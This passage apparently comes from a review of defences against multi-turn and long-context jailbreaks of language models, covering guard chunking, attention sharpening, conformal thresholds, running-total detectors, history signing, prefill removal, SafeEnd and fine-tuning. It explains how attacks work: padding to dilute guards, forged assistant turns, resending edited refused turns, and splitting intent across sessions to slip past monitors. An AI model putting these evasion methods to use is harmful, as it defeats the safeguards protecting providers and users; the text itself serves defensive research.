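False alarms rose much more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because the chunks were not equally difficult. The safe passages came from safety benchmarks, some of which include harmless questions that sound alarming, and each passage filled only one or a few chunks. The rest of the text came from Wikipedia, and the researchers had already discarded any piece that one of their screening guards marked unsafe. Mistakes also seem to cluster. Going from one chunk to four added 6.5 points to the false alarm rate, about as much as going from 64 to 128.

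Even so, the guards flagged nearly half of the longest harmless texts, and a real conversation has no such screening. Smaller chunks raised the false alarm rate, which reached 75.5% for 64-word chunks at the longest length. Choosing the chunk size by length and type of text kept the average false alarm rate across all lengths to 29.4%, compared with 16.9% for the guards alone.

The researchers also replaced the Wikipedia text with real conversations. Unsafe recall fell from 68.7% to 27.3% as the text grew, and chunking raised F1 from 47.0% to 71.0%. They did not report a separate false-alarm rate for this test, although a chatbot company would need that rate most.

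### Sharpening the guard's attention

The second remedy changes how the guard reads. In the attention formula given earlier, exp(zᵢ/τ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ/τ), a lower τ makes the highest scores dominate more strongly. Each score is:

zᵢ = q·kᵢ ÷ √d

The score zᵢ measures how well token i matches the current token in an attention head. It is the dot product of two lists of numbers, q for the current token and kᵢ for token i, divided by the square root of d, the number of entries in each list. Normally τ is 1. Attention-head sharpening lowers τ only in the few heads that are best at picking out unsafe passages, to between 0.1 and 0.7 in these tests.

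In the earlier example, a customer's 10-token request for the codeword had a value of 20 per token and a 10,000-token article about ferns had a value of 1 per token, so the request received 2.0% of the attention. Halving τ squares these values to 400 and 1, which raises the request's share to 4,000 ÷ 14,000, or 28.6%.

Sharpening raised the average F1 on the main test from 64.9% to 76.4%. False alarms rose from 16.9% to 21.9%, and the guards processed 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens. Over all five tests, the average gain was 12.6 points, compared with 21.8 for chunking. Sharpening takes less computation than chunking and causes fewer false alarms, but it requires access to the guard's internal workings. It also gives more weight to whatever already scores highest, so if an attacker found filler that scored higher than the request, sharpening would make the guard more likely to miss the request.

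### Intent that no chunk contains

Chunking fails when the harm comes from how the messages fit together. When the garden shop's customer works towards the codeword with questions about a pond bird, each question is harmless in its own chunk. A guard that reads the whole conversation sees all the questions, but has to pick them out from everything else.

Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested how much of a conversation a detector should read at once. They used GradSafe, which pairs the user's text with a compliant reply, "Sure", and calculates the gradient, meaning how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. Unsafe requests tend to give similar gradients, so the detector compares each new one with an average from known unsafe requests:

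score = cosine similarity between the new gradient and the average unsafe gradient

One study scored groups of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score in each conversation. The attacks were 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 149 successful Crescendo conversations, which move gradually towards a request the model would normally refuse. For comparison, the study used 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

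The table gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen WildChat conversation. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Messages scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, reading more messages together made the human-written attacks harder to detect, which is consistent with dilution. On Qwen, it helped slightly, but no setting worked well. With three messages at a time, Crescendo's polite, factual questions scored as less suspicious than ordinary conversations about 69% of the time, so detection was worse than chance.

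The detector reads only the user's messages so that it can act before the model replies. It therefore misses the assistant's replies in a gradual attack, which often contain the harmful part. In the shop, the assistant, not the user, mentions and describes the bird.

The choice of harmless conversations made an even larger difference. Sheta and Masoudi first set the detector's threshold using 183 AI-written conversations on subjects such as cooking and travel, of which it flagged 8.7%. At the same threshold, it flagged 90.9% of the WildChat conversations. Some of these contained jailbreak attempts, which the researchers had left in as part of normal traffic. The WildChat conversations were also longer, and many included role-play or heated discussion. A detector's false-alarm rate on AI-written conversations is therefore a poor guide to its rate with real users.

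### A threshold with a guarantee

Any detector that produces a score needs a threshold, and developers often choose one by trial and error. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, instead set it so that the detector stops at least a chosen share of attacks. Their method has four steps:

1. After each turn, the software scores the conversation so far. A low score means that it looks like a jailbreak. The model has written its reply, but the user hasn't seen it yet.
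2. If the score is at or below a threshold, λ (lambda), the software withholds the reply and ends the conversation.
3. To choose λ, the developer collects attack conversations and marks the first harmful reply in each. The lowest score up to that point is the smallest λ that would have stopped the attack in time.
4. The developer picks the smallest λ that would have stopped enough of the attacks:

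number stopped in time ≥ (n + 1) × γ

Here n is the number of attacks collected and γ (gamma) is the share of future attacks that the developer wants to stop.

Suppose the shop's developer collects 19 attacks on the codeword and wants to stop 90% of future ones. The formula gives 20 × 0.9 = 18, so λ has to be high enough to stop 18 of the 19. The developer takes the lowest score from each attack, sorts these 19 scores, and uses the 18th smallest as λ.

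If a new attack comes from the same source as the other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls within the first 18 is at least 18 in 20, or 90%. The general form is known as a conformal guarantee:

P(a new attack is stopped before the user sees a harmful reply) ≥ γ

It holds for any score, good or bad, as long as the developer chose the score without using the collected attacks.

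The main assumption is that the attacks are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The messages within a conversation can still depend on one another, so an attacker may adapt to the model's replies. But if attackers learn what the detector blocks and change their methods, the new attacks no longer resemble the old ones. Zhang and colleagues examined this by setting the threshold with ten attack strategies and testing the detector on three others, including Crescendo. The detector usually still met its target.

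The guarantee is also narrower than it may sound:

- **It is an average.** A detector could meet a 90% target by stopping every clumsy attack and missing most of the skilful ones. The average also covers the choice of collected attacks, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that stops fewer than 90%.
- **It covers one attempt.** An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed at least once.
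- **It doesn't limit false alarms.** Ending every conversation immediately would satisfy it.

With too few attacks, the method sets an infinite threshold, and the software ends every conversation before the first reply. For a 95% target and 15 attacks, for example, the formula requires 16 × 0.95 = 15.2 stopped attacks, which is more than there are. A 95% target needs at least 19 attacks, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

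### How well the guarantee works in practice

The number of harmless conversations the detector interrupts depends on the score it uses. Zhang and colleagues combined two scores. The first comes from an existing guard model's estimate of whether the latest turn is a jailbreak. The second measures how unusual the turn is, using its average distance from the five most similar turns in a set of harmless conversations.

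They compared this with six existing guards, setting each detector's threshold so that it interrupted 5% of harmless conversations. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded. In half of the tests, instructions had made the target model unusually willing to comply.

| Attacks and target model | Best existing guard | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.4% | 19.8% |
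| Written by people, compliant Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.2% | 47.2% |
| Written by Gemini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Written by Gemini, compliant Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Written by GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Written by GPT-4.1, compliant GPT-5 | 3.8% | 3.4% |

The combined score helped most against human-written attacks, but those tests had fewer than 90 attacks each. On the compliant model, the success rate fell from 56.2% to 47.2%, a difference of only eight conversations. When the researchers let the detector interrupt 12.4% of harmless conversations, 23.6% of the attacks on that model succeeded. A 95% target would have required more interruptions.

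The AI-written attacks looked much easier to stop, but those tests used harmless conversations also written by AI, while the tests of human-written attacks used real conversations from WildChat. The same difference ruined the GradSafe threshold.

Conf-Guard follows the whole conversation, but most of its scores apply only to the latest turn. Giving a guard the earlier turns often made it worse, which is consistent with dilution. When Llama Guard 3 was given them, more attacks succeeded on five of the six test sets, and on one the success rate rose from 22.6% to 60.6%.

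Conf-Guard can still catch a gradual attack if the final reply is recognisably harmful. In the shop example, it would check the reply "heron" before the customer received it. But if it flagged replies containing that word, it would also interrupt a customer who was just curious about pond birds.

### Adding up weak evidence

Another detector keeps a running total of suspicion over the conversation. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, read the activations of Qwen2.5-7B before each reply and used a small classifier to turn them into a risk score. They then added up the evidence:

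Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

Gₜ is the total after turn t, Λₜ is the risk at that turn, in log-odds, and κ is the average risk in harmless conversations. The detector raises an alarm when Gₜ reaches a set level.

Suppose κ is −3 (a risk of about 5%) and the alarm level is 4. The customer working towards the codeword sends four messages, each with log-odds of −2 (a risk of about 12%). Each message adds 1 to the total, so the alarm sounds on the fourth. A detector that flagged only individual messages with a risk above 50% would miss all four.

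When the total is close to the alarm level, SafeDream also simulates eight continuations with messages typical of attacks and eight with harmless messages, each three turns long. If the attack messages would raise the total much more than the harmless ones, it sounds the alarm early.

Yan and colleagues measured how early the warning came:

lead = turn of the first harmful reply − turn of the alarm

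On three sets of multi-turn attacks, the average lead over the harmful reply was 1.06 to 1.20 turns, and the false-alarm rate was 6.6% to 8.0%. Five guards that judged each turn separately had negative average leads, meaning they usually reacted after the harmful reply. The comparison disadvantaged at least one of them, WildGuard, because the researchers had set it up to judge replies, so it could hardly have flagged a harmful reply before the model wrote it.

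Shuffling the turns gives better evidence for a running total. On the main test set, it lowered the AUC from 0.91 to 0.63, and a version that processed each turn separately scored 0.52, close to guessing. The sequence therefore contained information that individual turns did not.

The lead also depends on what counts as a harmful reply. In the main results, two of three classifiers had to agree that a reply was harmful. When one was enough, the alarm came an average of 1.53 turns too late on the main test set. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations, and the researchers replaced any that a classifier flagged, so false alarms with real users could be much more common.

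SafeDream has been shown to work on only one small model. It needs the model's activations, so a business that uses a closed model through an API could not run it, though the model's provider could. Conf-Guard's method for setting a threshold would in principle work with SafeDream's running total, but neither paper tests the combination.

### When attacks are rare

A detector can look accurate in a test and still produce mostly false alarms in use, because attacks are far more common in test sets than in normal traffic. The share of alarms that are real is:

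precision = TPR × a ÷ (TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a))

Here a is the share of conversations that are attacks, TPR is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and FPR is the share of harmless conversations that it flags.

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, give figures that show the effect. They work for Zscaler, a security company, and built a detector that summarises each turn and then looks for patterns across the summaries. It caught 92.1% of attacks with a precision of 95.9%, on a test set in which about 42% of conversations were attacks. Those figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 2.8%. If both error rates stayed the same, 100,000 conversations would give these results:

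| Share that are attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.7% | 38,400 | 1,640 | 95.9% |
| 1% | 921 | 2,790 | 24.8% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 2,810 | 3.2% |

With one attack in every 1,000 conversations, about 30 out of 31 alarms would be false, although the detector itself hadn't changed.

The detector also reads only the last 24 turns and at most 256 tokens of each, so a customer could hide a request deep in a pasted article or push early messages out of range by continuing to chat. Any monitor that checks each session separately will miss intent that an attacker has split across several.

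Earlier warnings make false alarms more common. When Yan and colleagues removed the running total from SafeDream, it reacted sooner to single suspicious turns. The average lead rose from 1.11 to 1.49 turns and the share of attacks caught rose from 88.7% to 93.8%, but the false alarm rate also rose, from 7.9% to 13.8%. In 100,000 conversations with 100 attacks, the faster version would catch about five more attacks and raise about 5,900 more false alarms.

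Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an alarm does. If it ended the conversation, even the slower version would cut off about 7,900 harmless users to stop 89 attacks. If it instead triggered a slower, more careful check that cleared 95% of the false alarms and confirmed 90% of the real ones, about 395 harmless users and 80 attackers would still be flagged. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Detectors trained on similar data probably share some mistakes, so a real second check would clear fewer false alarms.

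## Limiting the damage by changing what the model reads

A detector has to judge whether a conversation is an attack, and it sometimes wrongly flags innocent customers. The software that assembles the context can also reject history that the model didn't write, add a reminder to every request, or leave out old material, none of which requires that judgement.

### Storing or signing the history

Russinovich and Salem proposed defending against false history by storing conversations on the provider's servers or by signing them, but they tested neither defence. They expected storing every user's conversations to be expensive, and signing to scale better because the caller, not the provider, would keep the text.

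A simple signing scheme would work like this:

1. After each reply, the provider's software computes a short code from a secret key and the conversation so far.
2. The caller sends the code back with the history and the next message.
3. The software computes the code again from the history it receives. If anyone has changed a word, the codes differ and the software rejects the request.

The code has to cover the whole conversation. If it covered only individual replies, a tester could ask the garden shop's assistant for help choosing a fern, get a genuine "Yes, of course", and move that reply after a request for the staff codeword.

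Even a code that covers the whole conversation lets the caller return to an earlier turn. If the assistant refuses at turn six, the caller can delete that turn and try a different message, because the code for the first five turns is still valid. Microsoft's testers did much the same in the Crescendo experiments, editing refused messages and resending them. Storing the conversation on the server prevents this only if users can't edit a message or branch from an earlier turn.

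For open-weight models, Russinovich and Salem suggest building the signature check into the model. But anyone with the weights can modify them, so the check might not last long.

### What Anthropic's interface checks

By November 2026, Anthropic had introduced features close to both measures, though not to stop jailbreaks. One, a beta feature, stores threads, which makes replies start sooner. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a thread expires five minutes after its last request. If the shop's customer returns ten minutes later, the shop needs its own copy of the conversation.

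The other feature concerns Claude's reasoning, which the interface returns in encrypted "thinking blocks" that the caller sends back on later turns. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, on models with this feature, a block is valid only if the system prompt, tools and messages that came before it are unchanged. If the caller edits any of these, the interface returns an error or, if the caller prefers, drops the affected blocks. This check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four other models.

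Anthropic introduced the check to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output. Editing the earlier turns could make Claude print its hidden reasoning.

The check therefore protects the reasoning but not the answers. A made-up reply has no thinking block to check, and a caller can remove the real blocks and continue the conversation. The interface also accepts turns from other companies' models. The sample code in Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* includes an earlier assistant turn in plain text without a thinking block. A tester could apparently still give Claude a history in which it offers the codeword to members of the loyalty scheme.

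The check causes problems for developers who edit the conversation history for good reasons, such as to summarise old turns, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. On models with the check, these edits cause an error or make the model lose its earlier reasoning, and it may then write many more tokens. Anthropic offers alternatives that leave the earlier turns unchanged, including system messages that the developer adds at the end of the conversation.

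Removing poisoned text is also an edit. If the shop deletes a supplier's hidden instruction from its history, Anthropic advises removing every thinking block after the point where the instruction first appeared. Later reasoning may repeat the instruction or rely on it. Later replies may too, and the shop would have to check those itself.

### Removing prefilling

Newer Claude models reject prefilled replies, so a tester can no longer make the assistant continue from "The staff codeword is". In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling for ordinary uses such as controlling an answer's format, skipping introductions and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Anthropic now tells developers to use system prompt instructions instead.

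In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, the developer ProAndMax complained that the removal came without a deprecation period. ProAndMax wrote a tool that converts the prefilled opening words of a reply into a system prompt instruction. The model can decline to follow an instruction, but it could not keep prefilled words out of its reply.

Agno's software for building agents instead adds a user message when a conversation ends with an assistant message. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes silent failures and malformed requests in such conversations before the change. The caller's text stays in the context as an earlier assistant turn, so the interface accepts it as false history when it would have blocked it as a prefill. The model still writes the start of its own reply, where shallow safety training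 has most of its effect.

### Attacks that need no false turns

Protecting the history doesn't stop Crescendo, because the assistant writes its own replies in that attack. It also doesn't stop an attacker from putting an invented dialogue inside one genuine user message. Response Attack worked about as well when its false conversation was moved into a single user message. Anil and colleagues tested many-shot jailbreaking with the user and assistant labels swapped, with the labels "Question" and "Answer", and with the dialogue translated into another language. In their test of insulting replies, these changes barely affected the exponent of the power law and seemed to make the attack more effective. Anil and colleagues suggested that safety training had not covered such formats.

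### Adding warnings and refusals

Developers can also add their own text without changing the conversation history. Anil and colleagues tested two versions of this in 2024 on Claude 2.0, using a 205-shot attack with requests involving deception. The attack succeeded 61% of the time with no defence, 54% with examples of refusals at the start of the prompt, and 2% with written warnings before and after the prompt. They did not test whether the warnings made the model less useful.

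The two defences differed in both content and position, so the test can't show which difference mattered. SafeEnd, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses a refusal example but puts it at the end. After each user's request, the software adds one fixed exchange in which someone asks for something harmful and the assistant refuses. SafeEnd needs no training and no access to the model's internals.

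The table shows the attack success rate on HarmBench requests without and with SafeEnd, as judged by LlamaGuard-3. PANDAS is a variant of many-shot jailbreaking that adds approving comments and adapts the topics of its examples.

| Model | Many-shot | PANDAS | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% → 4.2% | 68.0% → 4.5% | 77.0% → 0.0% | 60.0% → 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% → 3.5% | 44.0% → 3.8% | 48.8% → 0.0% | 42.0% → 0.0% |
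| GPT-4o | 10.2% → 4.5% | 10.5% → 4.7% | 46.0% → 0.0% | 89.3% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% → 4.2% | 10.8% → 4.5% | 57.0% → 0.0% | 36.4% → 0.0% |

On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the success rates of both conversational attacks also fell to 0.0% on all four models. Without the defence, Crescendo had succeeded every time on GPT-4o.

SafeEnd had small side effects:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
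|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmless prompts, XSTest | 9.0% → 9.2% | 19.3% → 19.7% |
| Refusal of harmless prompts, OKTest | 8.0% → 8.4% | 1.6% → 3.2% |
| Score on long documents, Loong | 28.4 → 28.0 | 31.4 → 31.0 |
| Score on long documents, LongBench v2 | 27.0 → 26.8 | 30.0 → 29.8 |

Qwen's refusals on OKTest doubled, though from a low level. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most 0.7 points on the two long-document tests. The extra exchange added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot prompt on Llama.

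These are strong results for such a simple measure, but the attacks were short. Average input length in the attack tests ranged from about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens, compared with nearly 70,000 for the longest attacks in 2024. In another test, SafeEnd kept the attack success rate to about 4% or less with up to 256 shots, but Chen and colleagues did not try it against very long harmless padding. They also left stronger adaptive attackers to future work, and an attacker who expects the added exchange might find a way to weaken its effect.

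The zeros may also overstate how well the defense works. The last request in the context is the one in the added exchange, so a model might respond to that instead of to the user. LlamaGuard-3 would probably count such a reply as a failed attack, even though the model had lost track of the conversation. The scores on ordinary tasks suggest that models rarely made this mistake on those tasks. A better test would end a long, heated but harmless conversation with a legitimate question.

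### Why the end works best

Chen and colleagues also moved the refusal example to other positions on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows how far it shifted the log-odds of a successful attack, using the reported rates:

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot success | Crescendo success | Shift in many-shot log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% | 77.0% | – |
| Start | 58.0% | 71.5% | −0.23 |
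| Middle | 42.5% | 55.8% | −0.86 |
| End | 4.2% | 0.0% | −3.68 |

By this measure, the same exchange had about 16 times as much effect at the end as at the start. The number of refusals mattered much less. An earlier defence with ten refusal examples lowered many-shot success on this model only to 55.0%. This suggests the warnings in the 2024 test worked largely because some came last, although nobody tested the warnings in each position separately.

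Chen and colleagues explain SafeEnd with their theory that examples act like temporary fine-tuning. On this view, the refusal adds a correction that shifts the model's activations at the harmful request back towards refusal. But Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so text after the request can't change the activations at the request. It can only affect later positions, including the point where the reply begins.

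Their formula also ignores the order of the examples. The rival account that treats the examples as evidence ignores it too, unless it gives recent evidence more weight.

Recency is a simpler explanation, and it fits both the recency bias that Dai and Patel found and the benefit of repeating a safety limit to GPT-5.5. The model could also be copying the refusal just before its reply, but copying alone would make it refuse harmless requests too, and it rarely did so on the two refusal tests.

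Another possibility is that any exchange placed there would interrupt the attack. An experimenter could test this by replacing the refusal with a harmless question and answer of the same length.

If the software sent SafeEnd's exchange as two separate turns, the request would end with an assistant message, which newer Claude models reject. Anthropic does let developers add a system message after the latest user message, and this could carry a warning. Anthropic's instructions are to keep that message in the history, so a 20-token warning on each of 200 turns would take up 4,000 tokens. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, recommends temporary system messages for reminders that recur on every turn.

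### Shortening the context

A shorter context leaves less room for examples and padding. In the 2024 tests on Claude 2.0, a limit of 32 exchanges would have prevented most of the successful many-shot attacks involving deception. It should also help against the sharp rise that Kim and colleagues saw near 128,000 tokens. A limit would do little against attacks that need only one false reply or a few genuine turns.

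Anil and colleagues considered a shorter limit undesirable because it makes the model less useful. Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant early on that she has a cat, and 40 messages later asks which flowers to buy. If the software has dropped the early messages, the assistant may recommend lilies, which are poisonous to cats.

Software can choose what to drop instead of cutting the oldest text. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes clearing old tool results, which would include the supplier's web page and any instruction hidden in it. Clearing them would not remove what the assistant had already written based on that page. It also costs money, because providers charge less for text they have already processed and cached, and each edit makes part of the cache unusable. Anthropic therefore recommends clearing a substantial amount at once.

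### Summarising it

A summary can keep the part about the cat and leave out the other 40 messages. But it loses the exact wording and often who said what, so it can present a customer's claim to be the new manager as fact. A safer summary would record that the customer claimed to be the manager, that nobody had verified this, and that the assistant refused to give her the codeword.

Anthropic offers a beta feature that summarises older turns and keeps recent ones word for word. This preserves the details a user is most likely to need, but also the last steps of a gradual attack. Snowflake's *Use threads with the Cortex Agent REST API* describes an interface that stores summaries in the same thread as the conversation, as a separate message type. If the original messages remain, a developer can compare them with the summary and correct it if it presents a claim as fact.

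An experimenter could measure the benefit by running the same attacks with the full history, with a summary, and with no history. They should also count how many of the facts needed for harmless requests survive in the summary.

### Starting again

A reset removes everything earlier in the conversation, including useful material. The closest evidence on resets comes from experiments that removed the history for other reasons. STAR and Response Attack succeeded less often without the history, but STAR still succeeded about two-thirds of the time on Llama 3 8B, and Response Attack's reworded request succeeded almost half the time. Resets should therefore help, but a request worded mildly enough can succeed in an empty context.

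Anthropic's interface runs classifiers that can stop a reply partway through. According to the company's *Handle streaming refusals*, the developer must then remove or rephrase the message that triggered the refusal, or clear the whole history. Otherwise the refusals will continue.

These options differ in how much of an attack they leave in place. If the shop's software removes only the last message, the earlier hints about the bird remain, and the customer can try a new wording. Clearing everything removes the hints, but also what the customer said about their cat. When the model refuses in ordinary text, the refusal stays in the history and makes later refusals more likely. A developer whose reset deletes that refusal loses protection similar to SafeEnd's that required no extra step.

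### Judging the newest request in a fresh context

Software can check the newest message separately by sending it, with the relevant rule, to a model that receives nothing else. If the check finds no problem, the main model answers using the full conversation history. With a 50-token message and a 200-token rule, the checking model reads 250 tokens, even if the conversation has reached 50,000.

Checking the request on its own should work well against padding, as long as the software separates the request from the surrounding text. In Shah and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled far fewer harmful requests when no related text surrounded them. If a customer pastes the fern article and the request into one message, the checker has to read both, unless the software splits the message into chunks.

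Checking a new message without the earlier conversation loses whatever the message refers to. On its own, "What is that bird called?" is harmless and "yes, please" means nothing. When Sheta and Masoudi's detector scored messages one at a time on Llama 3.1 8B, it did no better than chance on Crescendo attacks.

The software could first have a model rewrite the message so that it makes sense on its own, for example as "What is the name of the bird that the shop uses as its codeword?" The checker would then recognise the request. But the model that rewrites the message has to read the whole conversation, including any false history or padding. It might instead write "What is the tall grey bird that catches fish in ponds called?", which is accurate but omits that the bird is the shop's codeword. An experiment on this check would need to count the rewrites that keep this detail, the rewrites that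 omit it, and the legitimate questions that the checker wrongly blocks.

### Setting up the codeword assistant

The garden shop can easily store the conversation on its own server, which stops customers from editing the assistant's replies in their browsers. It can also add a system message after each customer message, telling the assistant not to reveal the codeword or give hints about it. The rule would then stay close to the assistant's next reply, even after 200 questions about plants or a long article about ferns.

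This reminder would help most at the start of the pond-bird conversation, just before the assistant reveals that the codeword is a bird. Once that hint is in the history, the assistant has to choose between giving away the codeword and refusing to name a common bird, which would puzzle a customer with an innocent interest in herons.

Taking the codeword out of the instructions is more reliable. The assistant doesn't need it to answer questions about plants, and it can't reveal a word it has never read, except by guessing. If staff have to prove who they are, ordinary software can compare the word they type with the stored one, limit the number of guesses, and pass the assistant only whether the two match.

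Developers can do this with any secret that exists only in the context, but not with dangerous knowledge that a model learned in training, because that knowledge is in the weights.

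## Limiting the damage by training and by acting on the model's internal state

To protect knowledge in a model's weights, a developer has to get the model to keep refusing even when the conversation is poisoned or padded. The developer can train the model further or adjust its activations while it runs.

### Whether training changes the exponent

In the power law for many-shot attacks, raising C only means the attacker needs more examples, while lowering the exponent α to near zero would make extra examples useless.

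In 2024, Anil and colleagues tracked C and α while Claude 2.0 went through ordinary safety training. The model first learned to imitate good answers, then went through reinforcement learning, in which it got a score for each reply. C rose, but α didn't fall. They thought the rise in C might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window, but combining the attack with another jailbreak lowers C again.

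They then trained the model on the attack itself, using prompts of up to 10 shots that ended in a harmless answer, and tested it with up to 30 shots. C rose again and α barely changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model gave the same result, and changing the share of many-shot prompts in the training mix made little difference. The floor, K, didn't noticeably change either.

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result in 2025 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their roughly 4,000 training examples included attacks of 8 to 65 shots, each ending in a refusal or a polite answer. Half of these attacks used the model's real role labels, and the other half put the whole false dialogue inside one user message with invented labels. The rest of the data was ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles.

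They measured how improbable the harmful answer was, plotted it against the number of shots on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line. A negative slope means that extra examples make the harmful answer more likely.

| Test set | Before fine-tuning, invented labels | After fine-tuning, real labels | After fine-tuning, invented labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as the training data | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
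| Harmful requests, second source | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third source | −0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Insults, same source as the training data | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Fine-tuning removed the downward slope on three of the four sets, but not on the first. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail on that set at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this too long for the model, whose context window they gave as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the attack could fit. On this set, the training may only have delayed the attack, much as it did in 2024.

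### Whether the two results conflict

| | Anil and colleagues, targeted training | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0, and a smaller version for reinforcement learning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Shots in the training attacks | Up to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Shots in the tests | Up to 30 | Up to 48 |
| Invented role labels in training | None reported | In half of the attacks |
| What they measured | Improbability of the whole harmful answer | Average improbability per token |

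The measures probably don't explain the disagreement. If the answers are of similar length, averaging over their tokens moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented labels, because they say the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training set without them. Length may also matter. The 2024 tests used up to three times as many shots as the training attacks, whereas the 2025 tests never exceeded the lengths covered in training. Training could protect against attacks up to the length it covered but fail against longer ones. However, length can't be the whole explanation. If the 2024 training had worked up to 10 shots and failed only after that, the curve would have bent at that point, but Anil and colleagues reported an unchanged power law.

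A straight-line fit also can't show whether the 2025 training raised K or lowered α, because both flatten the curve at high shot counts. Either change would be progress, and Anil and colleagues named both as goals for an effective defence.

So the measurements don't contradict each other, but the 2025 result does count against the claim that fine-tuning can never flatten the curve. Anil and colleagues had already written that qualitative changes to training might work better. Nobody has shown a flat curve at several hundred shots, where the attack did most of its damage. A good test would train one model with both recipes and attack it at that length.

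### Stripping role labels

A company can also delete any role markers from a user's text before the model reads it. An attacker who pastes in a false dialogue then has to invent substitute labels. Ackerman and Panickssery simulated this by giving the attacker random, plausible-looking labels.

The table shows the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after the longest attack on each set. The longest attack had 28 shots for the third source and 48 for the others.

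| Test set | No defence | Labels stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as the training data | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults, same source as the training data | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Stripping the labels by itself stopped nearly all of the attacks on the three harmful sets, but not the insults. Adding label stripping to fine-tuning made the harmful answers slightly less probable on three of the sets than fine-tuning alone did, but it didn't consistently flatten the slope further.

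This result may not conflict with the 2024 finding that changing the labels barely affected the exponent, because Anil and colleagues tested that only on insults. On insults, Ackerman and Panickssery found the same, with a slope of −0.013 both before and after stripping. They suspect that stripping helped with the harmful requests because Llama 8B was too weak to make sense of unfamiliar labels. A stronger model might recognise the labels as marking a conversation, and stripping would then help less.

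Stripping does nothing against a programmer who sends false turns through an API, since those turns arrive with real labels.

### What the fine-tuning cost

Training a model to resist examples could make it refuse too often, or stop it learning from examples at all. Ackerman and Panickssery checked for both. The fine-tuned model refused less often than the original on 200 harmless prompts that sound alarming, and at least as often on 200 harmful prompts.

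The test of in-context learning gave the model up to 64 examples in which a string of ones and zeros became a string of "odds" and "evens", with no instructions. The two versions did equally well. This is reassuring, but the training data included number sequences specifically to protect this ability, so a task less similar to the training data would be a stronger test.

Scores on MT-Bench, a test of short conversations, were also about the same (7.85 before fine-tuning and 7.73 after). The fine-tuned model did worse in long harmless conversations. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared replies in real chatbot conversations, it rated the original model's better 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's better 22% of the time. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery think more varied training conversations would fix this.

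They flattened the curves even more by training the model to predict some of the fake assistant's replies as well as the real reply. They decided against this method because the model might have learned to behave like the fake assistant.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Training against many-shot attacks deals with one kind of context. A broader approach is to teach the model whose instructions win when they conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how they did this at OpenAI with GPT-5-Mini. They define the ranking in terms of acceptable replies, starting with all possible replies and going through the roles from system to developer, user and tool:

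Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply satisfies both; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Here Cᵢ is the set of replies that role i would accept, Bᵢ is the set still allowed after considering that role, and ∩ means the replies in both sets. In the garden shop, the system message allows only replies without the codeword. If the customer asks for an answer in French, the model should reply in French without the codeword. If the customer asks for only the codeword, no reply satisfies both the system message and the customer, so the model ignores the customer's instruction.

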